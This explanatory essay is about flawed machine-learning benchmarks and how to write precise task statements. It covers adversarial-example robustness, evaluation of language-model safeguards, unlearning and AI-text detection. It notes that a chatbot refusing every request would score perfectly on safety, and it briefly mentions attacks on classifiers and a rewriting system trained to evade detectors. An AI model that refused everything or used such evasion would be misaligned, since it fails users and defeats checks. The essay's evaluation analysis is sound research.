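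Koch and colleagues consider some concentration healthy, because a community has to study a benchmark closely to learn what its scores mean. Borrowing can also be sensible, since some teams add new labels to suit the new task, but the catalogue does not distinguish them from teams that use a dataset unchanged. The figures also stop in mid-2021, before most of today's tests of language models existed. They show how far a flaw in a popular dataset could spread, but do not measure how many popular datasets have one.

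### The same faults in different fields

Liao and colleagues looked for such flaws by reviewing 107 papers that analyse how researchers evaluate machine learning in areas including image recognition, language, recommendation, reinforcement learning and data about networks. They call a flaw internal if it makes a comparison misleading even for the dataset used, and external if the score is sound but does not carry over to the wider task.

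| Fault | Kind | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Different code for the same method | Internal | In one simulated movement task, the best version of an algorithm earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 and another version 500 |
| Different settings for the same metric | Internal | Translation scores could shift by 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard were 0.14 apart |
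| Test examples repeated in the training data | Internal | About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, had duplicates in its training set |
| Weak methods chosen for comparison | Internal | A document-search method from 2004 beat every neural method developed up to 2019 |
| Shortcuts in the data | External | Models for detecting a collapsed lung looked for the chest drain that doctors use to treat it |

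Researchers can often fix an internal fault by rerunning the comparison on the same data, but an external fault may require new labels or a new dataset. This is one reason a poor definition can stay in use after its flaws are known.

These faults recur in fields that share few datasets, so the spread of any one dataset cannot fully explain them. Shared habits are a more likely cause. Liao and colleagues also drew a random sample of conference papers from 2016 to 2021 and examined the 103 that used benchmarks. These papers used 4.1 datasets on average, but more than 65% used three or fewer. Results on so few datasets are little evidence that a method works on the task in general.

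The 107 papers are largely critiques, so the review cannot show what share of all results is wrong.

### A convenient definition of robustness

Researchers studying adversarial examples adopted a convenient definition, criticized it, and then replaced it with one that had its own problems. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to a photograph, typically invisible to people, could make a neural network mislabel it. Other researchers turned this observation into a task.

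Let x be an image with the right label y, and let f be the classifier. An opponent may add a change δ to the image, provided that

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the limit. With the most common choice, p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any pixel. A typical limit is 8/255, so no pixel may change by more than 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. With p = 2, the norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as lists of numbers. The classifier succeeds on x if f(x + δ) = y for every permitted δ, and its score is the share of test images on which it succeeds.

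Under this definition, researchers can test a classifier on any number of altered images without having a person label each one, as they normally would, because a picture that differs so little from a photograph of a cat must still show a cat. The limit on the difference is also a number, so two teams can easily agree to use the same one.

### Which attacker needs small changes?

Many of the papers that adopted the definition presented it as a security problem. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers used essentially this definition, and asked which real attacker it described. They sorted attackers by what each could submit to the system and looked for an example of each kind.

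| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given item, altered visibly but with its content intact | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A banned visitor's disguise, where guards and face-recognition cameras watch an entrance |
| Anything that carries a particular content | Spam or malicious software |
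| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition |

The small-change task is closest to the first row. People watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate a cropped picture, so the pirate doesn't need to hide the alteration.

The most common example in the papers was a stop sign that someone had altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. But a vandal could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Signs also fall in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign in any case.

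Even if an attacker had to avoid notice, the norm would be a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel makes almost no visible difference, but it changes every pixel by 255, far beyond a limit of 8.

Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker may not need to alter an image at all. Every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary images, so an attacker with enough tries can wait for one. Many of the proposed defences increased the number of these mistakes, which made such an attack easier.

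Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with his colleagues on this point in the same paper. He argued that ordinary test images do not represent an attack either, because an attacker benefits most from mistakes that are easy to find and repeat. He said developers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by 38 when there is one. It is worth using if attacks make up more than 2/(2 + 38), or 5%, of cases. The break-even share was 7.1% for one published defence, while another was never the best choice, however common attacks were.

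### The case for the simple version

Goodfellow and two colleagues originally meant the norm-bounded task as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solutions would also work on other problems. By 2018 this had not happened. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions essentially optimised the score itself and did not seem to help against other kinds of change. They tested the leading defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken this defence under the standard rules, but it failed completely when they altered only the background and left the digit readable.

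Evaluation was also harder than expected, because a classifier's true score depends on the worst permitted change to each image, and finding that change is in general computationally intractable. Researchers instead search for a damaging change and report the result, so a weak search makes a defence look more robust than it is. Later work showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their developers had reported.

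Some reasons to study the task do not depend on a real attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness measures a different kind of progress from accuracy. A system may label ordinary images better than people do, yet small changes to the images can often reduce its accuracy to chance, which suggests that it reaches its answers very differently from a person.

The simple task is also part of a harder one, in which an opponent may make any change that leaves the content intact. Those changes include small ones, so a classifier that cannot withstand small changes will also fail the harder task. Success on the simple task shows much less. This argument applies only to the classifier, so a car that handles missing stop signs safely may be secure even if its sign detector fails the test.

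The old rules remained in use after the criticism. *Ares* (2022), which presents a simulator for contests between attackers and defenders, reports that practitioners still found the usual assumptions about attackers unconvincing. It cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples, but the reaction it quotes is that the subject "looks futuristic".

### What language models did to the definition

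Research then shifted towards language models, which the old definition did not fit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the newer problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

The limit on changes to the input disappeared first. With images, researchers needed a limit because the right answer depends on the input. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer. But developers want a chatbot never to produce certain harmful text, whatever the user types, so no natural boundary separates permitted inputs from forbidden ones, which leaves some cases unclear. If a user types a harmful passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing new, and researchers have no agreed rule for whether that counts as a failure of the safeguards.

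Success is harder to define too. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Some of these judges count every answer except a refusal as harmful, even when it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can also get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful outputs.

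The older score penalized trivial solutions. A classifier that gives every image the same label is unaffected by small changes, but it scores badly because most of its labels are wrong. A chatbot that refuses every request, however, would get a perfect safety score because it produces no harmful text. Researchers therefore need a second measure of whether the system is still useful, and they have to decide what "useful" means.

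In a related area, an exact definition became vague. "Unlearning" originally meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the model was indistinguishable from one never trained on that example. With language models, the aim is often to remove a whole subject, such as the content of the Harry Potter books. A model might have learned much of the plot from reviews and encyclopaedia articles, so removing the books would not be enough, and it is unclear which other examples would also have to be removed.

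Researchers had thus followed only part of the 2018 advice from Gilmer and colleagues, who wanted realistic attackers but also wanted each paper to state precisely what its attacker could do. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that the new difficulties simply come from tackling real problems. They accept vague definitions when a paper demonstrates a serious and immediate danger, since people can recognise some harms without a formal definition. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, well-defined problems similar to the norm-bounded one, and they ask authors to say which purpose a paper serves.

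That recommendation carries the risk that Gilmer and colleagues described, because researchers could again spend years optimising a convenient score. Rando and colleagues reply that if the field cannot solve a carefully limited problem, it has little hope with the broader one. Since a decade of work has not solved the norm-bounded task, their argument supports modest expectations about language models, but it doesn't show that solving the limited problem would help with the broader one.

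### When progress carries over anyway

Imperfect benchmarks have also guided progress. The ImageNet competition popularised neural network designs that researchers then used widely. One of them, ResNet, beat an older design called VGG on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a different set of small photographs. Liao and colleagues report that, more generally, models that improved on ImageNet have continued to improve on CIFAR-10.

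For about a decade, researchers chose models by their results on the same few test sets. Textbooks warn that models chosen this way may suit those particular examples by luck. Liao and colleagues report that studies of ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST, a reading-comprehension dataset and more than 100 online competitions found little or no effect of this kind. Most of the evidence concerns classification, and tasks that require predicting a number may be more vulnerable.

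In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on new images they had collected by following the original procedure, and accuracy fell. Paullada and colleagues explain that the new test set had different statistical properties, largely because of how it combined the judgements of several annotators. A fall in accuracy does not by itself mean that earlier progress was illusory. If three models drop from 80%, 75% and 70% to 69%, 63% and 57%, their ranking is unchanged and the best model's lead has grown from 5 to 6 percentage points.

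Progress has carried over less well in other cases.

| Progress on | Checked against | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Yes |
| ImageNet | Chest X-rays | Training on ImageNet first helped, but a higher ImageNet score did not predict a better result |
| Resistance to small changes in an image | Other changes that leave the content intact | Apparently not |
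| Predicting a human driver's path | Driving in the nuPlan simulator | No, some rankings reversed |
| NAVSIM driving scores | Driving in the CARLA simulator | Mostly, for eight methods of very different quality |

Nobody designed these cases to isolate a cause, so any explanation is an inference from a handful of examples. They suggest that progress carries over when the easiest way to raise the score is to improve a skill that the second problem also requires. Both sets of photographs require a model to recognise everyday objects, while X-rays require it to recognise different visual details. Similar inputs are not enough, because a planner can learn to predict a driver's path from the car's recent motion, which does little to help it drive, even on the same roads. Likewise, developers could train a defence to withstand only the changes that the norm permitted.

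The effect of a flaw may depend on whether some methods can exploit it. Randomly wrong labels lower every good model's score by a similar amount, so they may not change the ranking. A shortcut raises the score of any model that learns it, so the ranking may reflect how well models learn shortcuts.

The size of the improvement matters as well. Oh compared leading models on ten benchmarks that average results over several datasets or subjects, and checked three things about each pair:

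- whether the average lead was more than a fifth of the typical variation in the lead between datasets
- whether the leader won on more than 60% of the datasets
- whether reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the datasets

More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. Suppose model A beats model B by 15 points on one dataset and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. A ranks first because its average lead is (15 − 9)/10, or 0.6 points. But it wins on only 10% of the datasets, and B would rank first if that one dataset were removed.

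On a 57-subject test of language models, such failures were most common among the top ten models, where researchers are most likely to claim a new record. The failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57. These results agree with Hand's warning that small gains can disappear when the problem changes slightly. The improvement in image classifiers over many years is much larger than the gap between two neighbours on a leaderboard, so it can carry over to new photographs even where the gap does not.

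## Writing a task statement and testing it before use

A task is easiest to correct before anyone has built a dataset for it. At that stage, researchers can use the procedure below to run checks that critics usually make years later.

1. Write down the intended problem. Say who needs the answer, what they will do with it, and what each kind of mistake costs. Leave out datasets and methods.
2. Fill in the five entries: inputs, outputs, cases covered, operating constraints and success check.
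3. Collect some borderline cases and ask two people to label them separately, using only the written statement. If they disagree, the statement is incomplete.
4. Try to satisfy the statement without solving the problem.
5. Look for a good solution that the statement would reject.
6. Revise the statement, repeat steps 3 to 5, and date the final version before testing any system on it.

Many of the attempts in step 4 take only minutes. A team can score a program that does nothing or always gives the same answer, remove the input the task is supposed to need, and look for help that the rules should forbid but don't, such as the Red Team's route editing before DARPA's race. Step 5 catches the opposite fault, such as when software tests reject a working repair because its author chose a different function name.

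Step 1 comes first because a task leaves out most of the problem behind it. *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (Mendling, Leopold and colleagues, 2023) describes a supermarket chain that wants full shelves, good service, low stocks and a profit. The chain might reduce restocking to the task of finding the shortest route past all its shops. But the shortest route will not fill the shelves if the warehouse sends the wrong goods, and a team that knows only the task has no reason to check what the warehouse sends.

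### Langford's rule

The machine learning researcher John Langford gives a reason to keep methods out of step 1. In *Don’t mix the solution into the problem*, a blog post, he describes defining a problem in terms of its solution as a common defect in research. He gives three examples:

- The learning problem is to find a good separating hyperplane, meaning a flat boundary between two classes.
- The goal of learning is to minimise (y − p)² + Cw², where y is the observation, p the prediction and w the model's parameters.
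- The loss function is the one that the algorithm optimises, whatever the real cost of mistakes may be.

The first two statements describe particular methods. A researcher who mistakes them for the problem may be surprised when a decision tree, which uses neither a hyperplane nor that formula, works well.

If the user cares about the number of mistakes, a task statement that measures squared error can lead a researcher to choose the worse system. Suppose the right answers are 0 or 1, and a prediction above 0.5 counts as 1. Model A predicts 0.6 whenever the answer is 1 and 0.4 whenever it is 0. It makes no mistakes, but its average squared error is 0.16. Model B is exactly right in 90 cases out of 100 and completely wrong in the other ten, so its average squared error is 0.10. A researcher comparing squared errors would choose B, even though A makes fewer mistakes.

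Langford accepts optimising a substitute. The error rate is hard to minimise directly because a small change to a model often leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, and so doesn't show how to improve the model. He asks researchers to state the real problem ("find a classifier minimizing error rate"), explain which substitute they used and why, and report the result in terms of the real problem.

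### The problem fingerprint

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework that helps researchers choose metrics for biomedical image analysis. The framework is based on a "problem fingerprint", a list of yes-or-no and multiple-choice facts about the problem. The researcher first states whether the task is to label whole images, find objects, mark the pixels that belong to a structure, or find and outline each object separately. Other items cover what matters to the user, the size and shape of the structures, the dataset, and the form of the system's output. A decision tree then leads from these answers to a set of metrics.

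Stating the kind of task can prevent a serious mistake. Researchers often score a marked-up image by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels that both the program and the reference marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked. Suppose a brain scan shows one lesion of 980 pixels and four lesions of 5 pixels each. A program that outlines the large lesion perfectly and misses the other four scores 2 × 980 / (1,000 + 980), or 0.99. That score is misleading if a doctor needs to count the lesions.

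The framework also follows Langford's rule. Developers often train a network to improve its Dice coefficient, but Maier-Hein and colleagues say that training on a measure does not justify using it for evaluation. The same kind of network might outline a tumour for radiotherapy or locate a cell for tracking. Radiotherapy needs an exact boundary and tracking may mainly need the cell's centre, so the two tasks should use different metrics.

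The framework came out of a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated surveys and revise the proposals until they largely agree. It involved 73 experts, five workshops and nine surveys, and every part of the decision tree needed more than 75% agreement. The journal version, *Metrics reloaded* (2024), appeared in *Nature Methods*.

Maier-Hein and colleagues had no independent standard for the best metrics, so they checked the framework by consensus, public feedback and worked examples. These checks show that experts accept the recommendations and can apply them to varied problems, but not that researchers who fill in a fingerprint build more useful systems than those who don't.

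### The REFORMS checklist

REFORMS is a checklist of 32 items in eight sections, for scientists in any field who use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Before working on it, Kapoor and Narayanan had suggested that leakage was common partly because reporting standards did not address it. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) developed *REFORMS* from three earlier checklists, two of them medical, and 19 researchers agreed on the final items. Most of the 19 had spoken at or organised a workshop on the reproducibility crisis, according to the project's website, *REFORMS* (2024).

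The table compares what the two instruments ask for.

| Entry | Metrics Reloaded | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Type of image problem | A reason why each input is legitimate |
| Outputs | Labels for images, objects or pixels; whether boundary, volume or centre matters | Definition of the quantity predicted |
| Cases covered | Whether the classes are as common in the data as in the population of interest | The population, how the data represent it, and where the findings should not hold |
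| Operating constraints | Optional measures of speed, memory and carbon footprint | The computing equipment used, but no limit |
| Success check | Metrics chosen through the decision tree | Metrics, their uncertainty and suitable baselines |

Kapoor and colleagues report some evidence that checklists can change behaviour. About half the papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, the share rose to over 75%, although supplying the materials remained optional. Other pressures to share code may have contributed, and a paper with shared code can still answer the wrong question. The figures also concern a different checklist from REFORMS, which is supported mainly by its authors' agreement and by the many published errors that its questions address.

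### "Detect text written by AI"

This familiar task is suspect under Langford's rule, because detection is a solution to a problem that the task's wording doesn't state. A university that wants to know whether students can construct an argument could hold a supervised exam instead of using a detector.

Suppose the university has nevertheless decided to screen coursework. Its intended problem is to find essays containing passages that AI composed, so that a tutor can talk to the student. A student gets undeserved credit if the detector misses such an essay, and an innocent student faces an accusation if it raises a false alarm.

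The next difficulty is that many texts have mixed authorship. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of "LLM-generated text". One survey they quote includes any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a student's essay if a chatbot had corrected one comma. Another restricts the term to "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent content", which would exclude a rambling essay written entirely by a chatbot.

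Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish 300 human-written texts to different degrees and ran twelve AI-text detectors on the results. GLTR, an older detector, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts and 40.9% of those with "extremely minor" changes by GPT-4o. Three commercial detectors flagged 32% to 65% of the texts with equally slight changes by Llama 2, an older model.

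Saha and Feizi count these flags as false alarms. By contrast, *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), a study of peer reviews, describes detecting lightly edited texts as a challenge for future work. A detector that ignores light editing would therefore do well in the first study and badly in the second. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) separately criticizes tests that alter only the human texts for treating human and machine texts differently.

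More recent detectors can recognise AI editing as a separate category. Thai, Emi and colleagues trained a model to estimate how much AI had edited a text (*EditLens*, 2025). Some of them work for Pangram, which sells a detector. Pangram's detector now has four categories, two of them for AI-assisted writing, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compares EditLens with a simple classifier based on 14 measures of style, such as vocabulary variety. The table gives the AUC for telling each pair of text types apart, where guessing scores 0.5.

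| Detector | Human or generated | Edited or generated | Human or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style measures | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| EditLens, larger version | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Both combined | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The task "detect text written by AI" does not specify whether edited essays count as human or AI, and the choice of detector depends on the answer. The style measures handle these essays better if they count as human, while EditLens does if they count as AI. The comparison is not entirely even, since Shan and colleagues trained the style classifier on their own collection of texts but took the editing instructions from EditLens's developers.

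A score for the amount of editing would not settle the matter either. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines the overall amount as S = QM, where Q is the share of words affected and M is the average strength of the changes. If AI lightly rewords half an essay, with Q = 0.5 and M = 0.2, S is 0.1. If it inserts a new passage that makes up a tenth of the essay, with Q = 0.1 and M = 1, S is also 0.1. The university may permit the first use and forbid the second.

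Other researchers have chosen different targets. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) distinguishes who created a text from who edited it. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) estimates how much of a text's information came from a person, so a student who gave a chatbot detailed notes might score highly even if the chatbot wrote every sentence.

### Counting the false alarms

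Suppose a detector finds 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 0.02 × 950 = 19, so about 30% of the flagged students are innocent. If only ten of the 1,000 essays are machine-written, it correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 20.

These figures assume that every essay is written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine. If 300 of the 950 students had used AI to polish their own work, and the detector flagged 40% of those essays, it would add 120 flags. Whether those flags are correct depends on whether the task statement defines AI-polished essays as machine-written.

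Whether the false-alarm rate is measured per essay or per student also matters. At a 2% rate per essay, a student who submits ten essays has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a student whose natural style resembles AI text could be flagged repeatedly. *Attacking Only Half the Data* cites a 2023 study that found false-alarm rates above 60% on English-language test essays by non-native speakers.

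Accuracy alone would be a poor success check, because a program that never flags anything classifies 950 of the 1,000 essays correctly, or 95%, compared with 976 for the detector.

### The statement rewritten

The university could replace the original phrase with the following statement. The numbers are choices that it would have to defend.

| Entry | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The final text of one essay, at submission |
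| Outputs | A flag if AI composed any passage of 100 words or more, with the passage marked. Correcting or rewording the student's own English sentences does not count as composing; translating does |
| Cases covered | English coursework of 500 to 2,000 words, by native and non-native speakers, with or without AI polishing; AI passages that students have altered by hand or with rewriting tools |
| Operating constraints | An answer within a day, with no human reader; essays stay on the university's computers |
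| Success check | On essays written under observation, the system flags at least 90% of those with an AI passage and at most one in 1,000 of the others, with both limits met separately for non-native speakers. A marked passage must match the real one |

The clause about translation comes from step 3. A student might write a paragraph in Spanish and have AI translate it. If the university allowed this, two identical English paragraphs could need different labels, depending on a draft that the detector never receives. The university would then have to add drafts to the inputs, so this version of the task statement prohibits undeclared translation instead.

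Step 4 exposes a fault in the last sentence of the success check. If "match" means that the marked text includes the AI passage, a detector can satisfy that sentence by marking the whole essay whenever it raises a flag. The university could instead divide the number of words that are in both the marked text and the AI passage by the number that are in either, and require at least 0.5. Marking all of a 1,000-word essay that has a 200-word AI passage would then score 0.2. Programs that always flag, never flag or flag at random already fail, because none can meet both error limits.

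At these limits, the 1,000 essays would produce about 45 correct flags and one false alarm. Testing whether a detector meets the limits takes a lot of data. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI-generated ones. But a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, 15 times the university's limit, would make no errors on 200 human texts about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the university would need about 3,000 suitable human essays without a false alarm. The test in *Synthetic Sources?* also included no mixed texts.

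*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) provides more relevant evidence, because it measured false alarms on real applicants' essays from before ChatGPT. Both commercial detectors had low false-alarm rates when only the label "AI" counted as an alarm. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident judgements also counted. These results can help test the limit for unaided essays, but essays from that period cannot show how the detectors label a draft that a student has polished with a chatbot.

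The flags Saha and Feizi report on polished essays now clearly count as false alarms, though only for the detector versions of early 2025. Shan and colleagues' comparison of edited with generated text also becomes relevant. But an AUC covers all possible thresholds, and the lowest false-alarm rate at which they report detection is 5%, 50 times the university's limit.

Altered AI passages are likely to be the hardest to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that detection fell significantly when people edited the AI text by hand. *Attacking Only Half the Data* cites a 2026 rewriting system, trained to evade detectors, that cut the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. None of these studies shows that a detector meets the rewritten task statement, so the university has good reason to reconsider the supervised exam.

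### Objections to precise definition

Making a task statement precise too early can commit researchers to the wrong problem. *problems not algorithms* (2009) retells a story from the numerical analyst William Kahan about people who asked for the roots of polynomials. Their request was precise, but the polynomials came from symmetric matrices, and they actually wanted the matrices' eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space.

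Finding a matrix's eigenvalues as the roots of a polynomial can make the problem much harder. The 2×2 identity matrix has the polynomial x² − 2x + 1, whose only root is 1. If a rounding error changes the last coefficient to 1.0001, the roots become 1 ± 0.01i. They have moved by 100 times the size of the error and are no longer real, although the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix always are. Researchers made progress by working on the eigenvalue problem directly.

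The story supports step 1, because asking what the roots were for would have revealed the matrix. But people do not always know what they want until they have seen some data or a failed attempt. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that useful research can begin with a dataset, or go back and forth between data and theory, and ask researchers to say which approach they took. A team can write a rough statement early and revise it, as long as it dates each version and does not compare scores across versions as if the task had stayed the same.

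Some problems may have no definitive formulation. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked" and argued that people's understanding of them depends on the solutions they have in mind. This conflicts with Langford's rule, which assumes that a problem can be stated without its solution. How a university should respond to AI writing is a plausible example. A lecturer who favours exams sees a problem of assessment, while one who favours detectors sees a problem of cheating, and they can't use a dataset to determine who is right.

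A task statement cannot resolve that disagreement, but it can show that the choice between solutions is not just a technical detail. The rewritten statement shows that the university has chosen to police passages of 100 words, so people who disagree can object. Where a task must stay vague, Mendling and colleagues point to interactive systems, in which a person adds background knowledge and judgement to the program's output. The statement should then specify what the person contributes, and the success check should apply to the person and the program together.

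A third objection is that general-purpose models have no single task. One chatbot may translate a letter, repair a program and plan a holiday, and nobody could list every use in advance. Kapoor and colleagues call such models a "grey area" for REFORMS and leave authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful. They also warn that companies can change proprietary models without adequate notice, so a task statement that involves a proprietary model should name its version.

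But each claim about a general-purpose model still concerns a particular task. The claim that a model "translates news from Chinese as well as a professional" needs the same five entries whatever else the model can do. Maier-Hein and colleagues also treat each task separately when one dataset serves several purposes. If a clinician wants to know whether a tumour has grown and also wants its outline, their framework recommends metrics for each question separately.

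This reply does not cover claims that a model is useful or safe in general, because any collection of task statements includes only the uses somebody thought of. Developers can sample what people actually ask for, as Slinko and colleagues did with programmers' messages, and add statements for common or dangerous uses they had missed. But the sample comes from past use, and people may ask the next model for things nobody would have asked of the last one.
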